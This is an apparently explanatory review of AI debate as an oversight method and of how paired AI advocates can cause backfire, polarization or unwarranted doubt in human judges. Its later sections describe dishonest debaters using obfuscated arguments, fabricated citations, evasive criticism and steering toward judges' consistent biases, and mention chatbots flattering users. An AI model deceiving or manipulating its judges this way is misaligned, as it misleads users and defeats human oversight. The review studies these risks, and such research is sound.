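# Backfire, polarization and unwarranted doubt when people hear opposing AI arguments

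## What can go wrong when people hear both sides

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a person, the judge, who decides which of them is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worked out the idea at OpenAI as a way of training AI, with the judge's verdicts serving as the reward from which the systems learn. Someone who only wants to know what to believe could also use this format. If one AI argues well for a wrong answer, a second AI arguing the other side might keep that person from being misled.

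How well hearing both sides protects people depends on how they react. They may correct a mistaken belief, but they may also hold it more firmly, move further from people who disagree with them, or begin to doubt something they had good reason to believe. Psychologists, political scientists and media researchers have studied these reactions for decades, mostly without AI and more recently with chatbots making the arguments.

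### From training method to advice

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One system's win is the other's loss. Asked where to go on vacation, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no reply left that is likely to change the judge's mind. The systems follow a single line of disagreement to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, so the outcome is good evidence only if both sides chose their best line of argument.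 The method also depends on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Much of this changes when the judge is a user with her own question. In the training version, the debate is a way to train a system, which can then state its answer without debating anyone. The user wants the debate itself. The systems in the 2018 game are also allowed to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. *Paired AI advocates* are two AI systems assigned to argue opposite sides of a question in front of the same person, so whenever the question has one right answer, one of them is arguing for the wrong one.

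Doubt can also do more harm among the public than in AI training. Irving and colleagues considered an honest admission of ignorance acceptable and a successful lie potentially disastrous. That ranking makes sense for training, where an undecided judge probably wastes little more than one example. But a parent left undecided about a well-tested vaccine may leave a child unprotected.

Even so, AI debate could easily move from training models to advising people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) already describes the proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI. A developer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments*, presents a small public website where language models argue opposite sides of a question. The developer hopes eventually to rank the models by how often they change minds. This ranking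 is risky because it would give a model the same credit for talking someone out of a true belief as out of a false one.

Irving and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They worried that people judge arguments by whether they already accept the conclusion, in which case no reply could correct a judge who starts out wrong. They also worried that a judge's view might keep changing with each new statement, and suggested asking for the judge's view during the debate to check. They noted that debate would be useless if the winning strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Their one formal experiment could not test any of these concerns because the judge was an image classifier.

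### Three bad outcomes and how to measure them

*Backfire* means that hearing an argument moves a person's belief away from the argument's position, compared with what they would have believed without hearing it. *Polarization* means that people or groups move further apart in their opinions (issue polarization) or come to dislike the other side more (affective polarization). *Unwarranted doubt* means that people become less confident in a well-supported claim than the evidence justifies.

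Psychologists call how sure a person is of a view *attitude certainty*, which is separate from the view itself. One person can be sure that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, while another gives a medical claim a one-half chance because she has no idea whether it is true. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person says "80 percent" about many claims, about 80 percent of them are true.

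The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), taken over people or questions. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a person who answers "one half" to everything scores 0.25. People score better when they are well calibrated and when they can tell true claims from false ones.

Suppose 100 people consider a claim that is true and well supported. Eighty give it a probability of 0.9 and twenty give it 0.2. Their Brier score is 0.8 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² = 0.008 + 0.128 = 0.136, and nearly all the error comes from the twenty. Everyone then hears two AI advocates, one for the claim and one against. The table gives three invented results.

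| | The 80 | The 20 | Average belief | On the right side | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 80% | 0.136 |
| Correction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 100% | 0.040 |
| Polarization with backfire | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 80% | 0.1825 |
| Unwarranted doubt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 80% | 0.200 |

In the last two rows, the group is worse off than before, yet 80 percent still pick the right answer. A researcher who recorded only "true" or "false" would report that the exchange had no effect. Average belief can also mislead, since it rises by a point in the polarized case. In the last row, the gap between the two camps shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 because the well-informed majority has lost most of its confidence. A researcher who looked only at the gap would call this a success.

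When people hear both sides, the drop labeled "backfire" in the third row can have two causes. Someone who falls from 0.2 to 0.05 may have recoiled from the advocate for the truth, or may simply have found the other advocate persuasive. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a researcher needs additional groups that hear only one of the advocates to tell them apart.

Averages also hid changes in belief in a real experiment on medical self-diagnosis. *What's the Difference?* (2026) found that people's confidence rose by an average of 0.96 scale points when an AI agreed with their diagnosis and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. The drop was small partly because disagreement had two different effects. Some people became moderately less confident, while others adopted the AI's diagnosis about as confidently as they had held their own, so their confidence barely changed even though their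 belief did.

Recording people's probabilities before and after they hear from the AI avoids much of this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) collected 60,252 such pairs around AI recommendations. People with extreme starting beliefs barely moved when the AI confirmed them and moved more when it contradicted them, while people in the middle made smaller updates. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people with strong prior beliefs still respond to an AI that disagrees. But the AI only gave recommendations, and no opposing advocate argued for the person's original view.

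### Why a control group is necessary

Before-and-after measurement can also mislead because survey answers contain noise, as Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) point out in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*. A person who rates a claim 1 out of 10 today may have given a lower answer than she usually would, and her next answer will then tend to be higher whatever happens in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, is strongest for people with extreme first answers and for questions that people answer inconsistently. The review describes a 2015 vaccine experiment by Horne and colleagues in which the adults most favorable to vaccines appeared to backfire. Horne's team attributed this to regression to the mean.

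In the 100-person example, regression to the mean would make the AIs look better than they should. If first and second answers to a question correlate at 0.7, the usual recommended minimum for a single survey question, and the overall spread of answers stays the same, second answers will be, on average, 30 percent closer to the group average of 0.76. Even with no debate, the eighty would then average about 0.86 and the twenty about 0.37. A researcher with no comparison group would wrongly conclude that the advocates had substantially corrected the misinformed and caused a little doubt among everyone else.

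Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how large this sort of drift can be. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. Half read a correction after each first rating, and the rest only rated the claims twice. On a typical claim, about 24 percent of people in the group without corrections raised their rating by two points or more, compared with about 13 percent in the corrected group. (The text swaps the two figures for the second experiment, but the stated result makes clear which is which.) Someone who had tested only the corrected group could have wrongly concluded that corrections backfire on one person in eight. The claims that people rated least consistently also showed the most apparent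 backfire.

Average belief in the false claims rose slightly among people who were questioned repeatedly but saw no correction, probably because a statement feels truer the second time someone sees it (the illusory truth effect). The comparison group should therefore answer the same questions at the same times as everyone else. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a replication that did this, with a baseline measurement, a group that saw no correction, and several questions per belief instead of one. The backfire reported in the original study did not reappear.

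Researchers studying paired AI advocates must also choose a comparison group, which determines what question they can answer. The usual comparison in AI debate research is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy among people who held strong views about COVID-19. Because everyone in the study talked to an AI, this comparison can show whether two AIs are better than one, but not whether two are better than none.

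In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also measured beliefs beforehand, to avoid mistaking existing knowledge for an effect of the debate, and also had no group without an AI. Accuracy among their debate judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent on questions with two options. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and a group that starts below that can be expected to improve somewhat without a debate, so the debate may not have caused all of the gain.

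### When losing confidence is an improvement

Some people who become less sure after hearing both sides are better off. Someone who is 90 percent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them has a Brier score of 0.33, where lower is better. If she lowers her confidence to 60 percent, her score improves to 0.24. Someone who is 90 percent confident and right on 90 percent of the questions scores 0.09, and the same drop in confidence doubles that score to 0.18. A researcher who measured only the drop in confidence could not tell these two people apart.

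The doubt row of the table contains both kinds. The twenty people who were wrong became less wrong, and the exchange did harm overall only because the eighty who were right lost more accuracy in total than the twenty gained. If the starting numbers were reversed, with twenty people at 0.9 and eighty at 0.2, an exchange that left them at 0.6 and 0.4 would cut the Brier score from 0.514 to 0.32. An exchange that pushes everyone toward the middle therefore improves accuracy overall when most people are mistaken but reduces it when most are right. This complicates any plan to show users paired advocates on every topic.

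People taking advice from AI are often overconfident, so some doubt may be useful. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, though less so after debate. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending and speed-dating outcomes with help from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. The advisers gave a prediction and a short reason and never answered one another, so the experiment is only a rough guide to debate, but it suggests that some disagreement can be healthy and that more is not always better.

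Doubt is healthy, rather than unwarranted, when people lose more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Researchers can check this only when the answers are known. On contested political questions, they have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether people can state the case against their own view.

Each kind of evidence has a different gap. Formal models of a listener with two advocates show what follows from assumptions about the listener, but not whether real people fit those assumptions. Laboratory and field experiments on opposing arguments have control groups, but the arguments are usually fixed texts, with no replies. The tobacco and climate campaigns show how a determined interest group can use doubt over decades, but they have no comparison group. Experiments on balanced news reports isolate the effect of giving two sides equal room, though mostly over a single sitting. Deliberative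 polls, in which a random sample of citizens discuss an issue with briefing materials and moderators, combine so many elements that the effect of hearing both sides is hard to isolate. Trials of persuasive chatbots usually involve only one AI. Trials of AI debate involve two, but mostly ask judges to pick a right answer, which is a narrower task than deciding what to believe.

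## Formal models of a listener who hears two advocates

Before a researcher can call someone's doubt unwarranted, she needs some account of how much confidence the evidence justifies. Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1, since the claim is nine times as likely to be true as false. On hearing something new, a listener should multiply her odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the new information was if the claim is true with how probable it was if the claim is false:

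new odds = old odds × P(information if the claim is true) / P(information if the claim is false)

Suppose a listener assigns a probability of 0.9 to a well-supported claim and then hears an AI argue against it. If a developer assigned the AI to that side, it would have found something to say whether or not the claim was true. The probability of hearing an opposing argument is then 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 0.9.

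A naive listener forgets about the assignment. She treats the argument as three times as likely to turn up if the claim is false, so her odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If a second AI then makes an equally strong argument for the claim and she is just as naive about it, her two mistakes cancel out and her odds return to 9 to 1. Pairing advocates rests on the hope that this will happen, but it depends on the two being equally persuasive. If she treats the second argument as only twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true, she ends at 6 to 1, or about 0.86.

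To fall to 0.5, she has to make a further mistake. She must treat something as 9 to 1 evidence against the claim, and since the arguments have canceled out, only the debate format is left. She may assume that people stage debates only about open questions, and so take the presence of two sides as a sign that nobody knows the answer. That would be sensible if the assumption were true, but it is wrong when a website will produce two advocates for anything a user types in.

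The quality of the opposing case can still be informative. Suppose an assigned critic finds a strong objection to 60 percent of false claims but only 20 percent of true ones, and makes a weak objection the rest of the time. A strong objection is then three times as likely if the claim is false, so a listener who was 90 percent confident in the claim should drop to 75 percent. A weak objection is twice as likely if the claim is true (80 percent against 40), so it should raise her confidence to about 95 percent. By the usual definition this is backfire, because an argument against the claim has made her surer of it, but she has reasoned correctly. She can do this only if she can tell strong objections from weak ones. If a persuasive AI can make every objection sound strong, a strong-sounding objection is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and she should ignore it.

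### When competition brings out the facts

For decades, economists have studied the similar problem of how someone should make a decision when everyone who knows the facts has a stake in it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the decision maker can verify what the parties report, so they can withhold facts but not invent them.

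Under these rules, a single interested party is sometimes enough. Suppose a car seller has an inspection report that scores the car from 1 to 10, which he can hide but cannot forge. A buyer who knows this will be suspicious of a hidden report, so sellers with a 10 will show theirs. A hidden report then means 9 at best, so sellers with a 9 do better by showing theirs too, and so on down to 1. The buyer learns the score without hearing from anyone else, but only because she knows that the report exists and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker, and that it is not generally sufficient for someone who is neither.

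When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for sophistication and background knowledge. Any fact that hurts one side helps the other, so one of them will always want to disclose it, and even a listener who never thinks about what people might be hiding hears everything. This is probably the best theoretical argument for paired AI advocates, which are opposed by design.

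Ordinary competition offers much less protection. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, modeled firms selling to customers who are too trusting when a firm doesn't disclose its quality. They found that neither competition nor savvier customers necessarily protect these people, and that campaigns to educate consumers can even encourage firms to exploit them. Companies with rival chatbots compete in this sense too. If both companies benefit when their chatbots flatter users, neither has a reason to expose the other's flattery.

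Even directly opposed advocates help a listener only if at least one of them knows the relevant fact and the listener can check it and see why it matters. In the vacation debate that Irving and colleagues imagined, the traveler can look up how long an expedited passport takes. She would have more trouble checking a disputed statistical method or a study she cannot find. When she cannot check a claim, the advocate for the wrong answer can invent a study as easily as its opponent can cite a real one. If both would make equally impressive claims whichever answer is true, those claims have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she learns nothing from them.

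Giving advocates a reason not to lie can help. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers settings where misreporting has a drawback for the person who does it, such as a manager who must divert staff from useful work to fabricate data. In its model, the only arrangement that is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion is to consult people with opposed interests in public, one after the other. AI debate closely resembles this arrangement. But an AI can fabricate a citation with almost no effort, so someone would have to add a drawback, for example by checking claims automatically and penalizing false ones in training.

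### When every report has two sides

Opposed parties can also leave the public knowing less. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, built a model of news coverage in which this happens even though the voter reasons perfectly and nobody in the news media takes a bribe. It works as follows:

1. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. Experts study it, and either they all reach the right answer or they split evenly.
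2. Two interest groups, one on each side, see where the experts stand. Each decides whether to pay an expert to speak for its position. This costs more when the whole profession disagrees with the group, because the expert loses standing among colleagues.
3. A journalist asks a randomly chosen expert for an opinion and then calls the group on the other side. If that group has an expert, the journalist reports that the issue has two sides. If it has none, the report gives only the first opinion.
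4. The voter reads the report and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each group gains more the further she leans its way.

If hiring an advocate is cheap enough when experts are split but too expensive when the advocate must defy a united profession, the groups hire only when experts are split. The voter can then infer that experts disagree when a report presents two sides and agree when it presents one, which is all she needs to know. Shapiro considers this the normal situation for most scientific news.

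Balanced reports stop informing the voter when the stakes are high. Suppose moving the voter from certainty on one side to certainty on the other is worth 1 to a group, and hiring an expert costs 0.3 in the same units when experts are united and 0.1 when they are split. Suppose also that experts agree 90 percent of the time, so that a randomly chosen expert is right 95 percent of the time. A one-sided report would put the voter at 0.95. By getting its own expert into the story, the losing group can pull her back to 0.5, a gain of 0.45 for a cost of 0.3. Both groups therefore always hire, every report has two sides, and the voter stays at 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Her score would have been 0.0475 if the journalist had quoted one random expert, and 0.025 if she had learned directly whether the experts agreed.

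Less reliable science can help her. If experts agree only 30 percent of the time, a one-sided report leaves her belief at just 0.65, and rebutting it may not be worth the money. One stable outcome is then that neither group hires anyone and she hears from one random expert, giving a score of about 0.23.

Shapiro also proves that the news can stay informative when there is only one interest group, so the breakdown requires two. Milgrom and Roberts reached a seemingly opposite result with a model in which the parties disclose facts that the listener can verify. Shapiro's voter learns only that there is an expert on each side, and cannot compare their reasons or ask a question. A debate between AIs could resemble either model, depending on how well the person can follow and check the arguments. If she cannot, assigned advocates are the extreme version of Shapiro's problem, because a second side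 is available for every question at practically no cost.

In this model, a two-sided report fails to inform the voter, but it doesn't talk her out of what she already believes. If she had started at 0.9, the report would have left her at 0.9. The model can therefore explain why a public never finds out that scientists agree, but explaining why people who already knew would start to doubt it requires assuming a less rational voter.

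Telling the voter where the experts stand would solve the problem, but Shapiro gives a reason journalists may not do so. A partisan journalist reports the experts' view whenever it suits her side, so an impartial journalist who wants to look impartial may prefer a vague two-sided report, even when she is free to say more. Companies that want their AI to seem politically neutral could have the same incentive. A journalist with a known bias can be more informative than an impartial one. When she quotes an opponent, the voter can infer that the first expert disagreed with her, since otherwise she would not have called a second source.

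For climate change, where the stakes are large and the evidence tends to lead experts to agree, the model predicts that people will learn little about the science from the news. Shapiro found that Americans who read a newspaper daily were only slightly more likely than others to say there was solid evidence of warming, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were, however, 18 percentage points more likely to know which party controlled the House of Representatives. American journalists were also nearly twice as likely as German ones to define objectivity as fairly expressing each side's position. German newspapers gave climate skeptics less attention, and the German public was more willing to accept that humans were causing warming. By contrast, the public quickly accepted in the 1970s that certain chemicals in spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. In that case, substitutes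 were cheap and industry had less to lose.

These comparisons fit the model but do not establish it. Countries differ in many ways besides their journalism, and Shapiro had data on only a few. He also notes that people may answer survey questions about climate change according to their ideology rather than what they believe is true.

### Why reasonable people can move apart

If two people with different starting beliefs hear the same debate and agree on what the evidence means, they have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favor of a claim raises a supporter's belief from 0.8 to 0.89 and an opponent's from 0.2 to 0.33. For this reason, many psychologists have treated moving in opposite directions as plainly irrational.

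Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that belief polarization can be rational when people disagree about another fact that affects what the evidence means. For example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

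The same thing can happen with a pair of conflicting studies, as in a famous experiment on biased assimilation (rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes). Suppose Alice and Bob each read one study finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both assume that a study has a 90 percent chance of getting the right answer if the experts' consensus is right, but only a 50 percent chance if the consensus is wrong, because of bias among researchers. Conflicting results have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they are right, so the conflict is evidence that the experts are wrong.

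Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the experts reject it. Her likelihood ratio is

(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09) / (0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.218 / 0.122 ≈ 1.8

and she rises from 0.8 to about 0.88. Bob's beliefs are the mirror image of hers, so he falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. Neither has made an error in reasoning.

With the same numbers, telling Alice and Bob that the experts reject deterrence would stop them from moving apart. But both would then take the conflicting studies as evidence for deterrence, and their confidence in it would rise to about 0.92 and 0.41, away from the experts' view. This happens partly because the example treats expert opinion as unrelated to the truth, which is hard to defend for most scientific questions. For the two to move apart in the first place, each must also believe that most experts disagree with them, and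 Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants in the original experiment thought this way.

To test whether people follow this logic, they gave 417 people a made-up medical case. Participants saw how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, Bayes' rule implied that they should become more certain of their first judgment. When asked to choose which test was accurate, 43 percent became more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control condition where the results should have made no difference. Without that question, participants in the first condition most often became less certain. People's starting beliefs therefore mattered in the predicted way, but most did not become more extreme even when they had good reason to. However, nobody had a personal or political stake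 in these diseases.

People may also diverge because they examine arguments unevenly. Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that it is reasonable to look harder at a study that contradicts one's beliefs, since it is more surprising. Supporters and opponents of a policy then find flaws in different studies and end up with different evidence. But according to Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kelly held that this justifies divergence only if people do not realize they are being selective. Someone who knows she searched only one study for flaws should not be surprised that she found flaws only there.

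Dorst replies that many people know they are being selective and diverge anyway. He treats Kelly's condition as one case of a limit on all standard Bayesian accounts, which is that a standard Bayesian can never expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction on average. The listener facing the critic described earlier has a 24 percent chance of dropping to 0.75 and a 76 percent chance of rising to about 0.95, which averages to exactly the 0.9 she started with. Real people, however, can often predict how their views will shift, so Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most theories that treat polarization as rational miss the main puzzle. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical reply, restates the puzzle with a student who is undecided on two partisan claims. The student does not know which party he will end up supporting, but he can predict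 that he will become surer that the claims are either both true or both false.

Dorst's solution relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure how she should respond to it. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters that has a solution if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. A player who finds the word should be certain of heads, but one who doesn't find it can't be sure whether she has missed something obvious. In his model, the player's confidence in heads starts at 0.5. There is a one-quarter chance that she finds the word and her confidence rises to 1, a one-quarter chance that she misses the word but rightly senses that there is one and her confidence rises to 2/3, and a one-half chance that there is no word and her confidence falls to 1/3. Her average confidence rises to about 0.58, although she moves toward the truth in all three cases.

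In an experiment, people whose puzzles had a solution if a coin landed heads gave heads an average probability of 57.7 percent, while those whose puzzles had a solution if it landed tails gave heads 36.3 percent. The gap was significantly smaller when the evidence was marbles drawn from urns, where the right response was clear. This shows that Dorst could predict how the groups would split, but not that the participants could have.

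Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a missing word, in that finding one is clear evidence but failing to find one leaves the listener unsure. If people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side, their views will move further apart even when they are trying to be accurate. Paired advocates might reduce this, because the opposing AI can point out flaws that a listener would miss in the argument she likes. Dorst cites research in which telling people to be unbiased did not help, but getting them to examine both sides equally did. On this account, advocates that rebut each other should work better than two separate statements.

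The strongest version of Dorst's theory, that someone could rationally predict a large shift in her own views, is open to dispute. To show this, Dorst has to assume that she forgets the details of each puzzle but remembers her conclusions. She then expects each step to make her more accurate, but would reject the whole series if it were offered in advance. Dorst admits that some readers will refuse to call this rational. He also suspects that the result would disappear if each step had to improve her beliefs about what it is rational to believe, as well as her beliefs about the coins.

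A modeler who is free enough to choose people's background beliefs can make almost any single shift in belief look reasonable. *Rational Irrationality* narrows the choice by fitting this kind of model to experimental data on climate beliefs, although a model can fit people's answers without describing how they reached them. Some patterns are irrational whatever a person's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin is red, black or green. Similarly, a listener to a debate would be irrational if she became surer of her view whether the case against it was strong or weak. Researchers can detect this only if they vary the strength of the opposing argument instead of showing everyone the same debate.

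## Why casting doubt can be easier than establishing a claim

Two advocates can cancel each other out only if they are equally persuasive, but one often has an easier job. A step-by-step argument for a claim needs every step to hold, so a critic only has to make the listener distrust one. If an argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. A critic who hasn't found an error can therefore still say accurately that there is a real chance of one.

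The listener can do little about this by herself. If exactly one of the twenty steps is wrong and she has time to check three, she has a 15 percent chance of checking the one with the error. If she instead doesn't know whether there is an error and finds none in the three steps she checks, her confidence in the whole argument should rise only from 82 to 84 percent, because seventeen steps remain unchecked.

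Some arguments can succeed even when one part fails. Suppose a claim has five independent lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough to establish it, and each has only a 50 percent chance of holding up. The chance that at least one holds up is 97 percent. If a critic refutes one of the five, that chance falls only to 94 percent, but a listener who thinks the claim depends on all five will think it has failed. AI debate could encourage this mistake. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, since this keeps debates short. For claims that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the other side overstated it.

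### When refuting a lie is easy

The same asymmetry can favor the truth, because a liar also has to make a case. This is the reasoning behind the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the liar's opponent knows which of the twenty steps is wrong, the listener has to check only the step it points to.

The two sides can also narrow down a disagreement. In an example from Irving and colleagues, an AI lies about how many prime numbers there are below a million. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to the false total, so at least one of them is also false, and the opponent says which. After about twenty halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

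Irving's team also had people play informal games in which two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and described it to a judge who could not see it. Lying was extremely difficult. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar might say it was a blade of grass beside a dog, but the honest player could reply that grass would continue above or below that spot. In the team's experiment with an image classifier as the judge, the players revealed a total of four pixels from a handwritten digit. The honest player won 60 percent of the games when the liar could change its story and 85 percent when the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance.

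These games suited honest players because nobody could fake a pixel. The conjecture also requires debaters of similar ability, since a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent cannot refute. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one. Experiments, including trials with chatbots, are needed to measure how much of an advantage truth has in practice.

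An advocate attacking a true claim can keep saying that the other side hasn't proved its case, and may not need to tell a coherent lie. Irving and colleagues describe one way to stop this in a debate over a long mathematical proof, which is to make the critic say where the *first* mistake is. If that step turns out to be correct, the critic loses and cannot move on to another objection.

### When nobody can find the flaw

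That rule works only if an honest critic can find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates between people, mostly on physics questions, and found ways to block several tricks that dishonest debaters used. To stop evasive answers, for example, they made debaters commit to specific claims. They found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which a few steps out of many are wrong and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which steps are wrong.

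Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have prime factors, but the test does not reveal them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot always tell which. If it could, it could find the factors by repeating the process with different values of X, and finding them is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two sides' arguments look different. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

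A debater builds such an argument by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater ends up with many plausible false claims, without having worked out which ones are false.

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim with a long argument whose flaw is hard to find, since the honest critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. It can also attack a true claim by saying the same about a long, sound argument. The two exchanges look nearly the same to the judge, because almost every step in the unsound argument is right too. If one of a thousand steps is wrong and she checks three at random, she has a 0.3 percent chance of catching it, so finding no error is almost no evidence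 that the argument is sound.

Human judges would also need to be implausibly precise. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a step to side with the honest debater. The honest debater cannot always offer a shorter argument, because experts often have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from long experience with similar problems. An advocate could therefore make a well-founded expert judgment look unsupported just by asking for the full argument.

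Barnes and Christiano gave worked examples of the tactic but did not measure how often it succeeds. They thought the tactic was less clearly useful in free-flowing debates, where a dishonest debater can do well with simpler tactics, such as ambiguity and changing the subject. Most people who use paired AI advocates would be reading free-flowing debates.

### A critic that only has to give probabilities

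Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which the critic never has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
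2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply that its earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points at the estimator's expense. If they imply an error in the other direction, the prover loses points.
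4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process with that claim, for higher stakes each time.
5. In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and her verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities in the scoring.

Suppose the prover supports a false answer with five claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. In an ordinary debate, a critic who had to point to the false claim would be wrong four times out of five. Here, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 0.8. The prover could then pick a claim at random and say that 0.8 is too low. If a person judges that claim, the prover gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 one time in five, so on average it gains nothing.

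Unlike an ordinary critic, the estimator has to put a number on its doubts, and it loses points when the number is too low. If it gives a probability of 0.3 to a claim that the prover can show to be true, the prover will pick that claim and gain 0.7.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under certain assumptions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the person's verdicts in the last round must be right. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A 5 percent chance of error in each study could create at most a 20 percent chance of overturning the majority. In a chain of twenty steps, the same chance of error per step could make the argument fail every time, if the errors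 never overlapped. (The theorem in an earlier version contained a mistake, which the July 2026 revision fixes with a new definition of stability.)

An honest estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable, though it needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. But a prover with a true answer will also lose if its only argument for that answer is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable when training an AI, but it could cause unwarranted doubt in someone who wants to know whether a treatment works. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many debates, so it does not ensure that a person reading a single debate can tell who is right.

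### Steering toward a judge's mistakes

The assumption that people judge the final claims correctly is demanding. Occasional random mistakes are manageable. If a judge is wrong 10 percent of the time at random, the majority of three independent verdicts is wrong only about 3 percent of the time. But if she makes the same mistake whenever a certain question comes up, asking again doesn't help, and a debater can try to bring that question up. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that consistent errors like this could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues suggested that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk, although adding more people with the same bias would not. Confirmation bias is one likely source of such errors, according to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues in *Confirmation Bias*.

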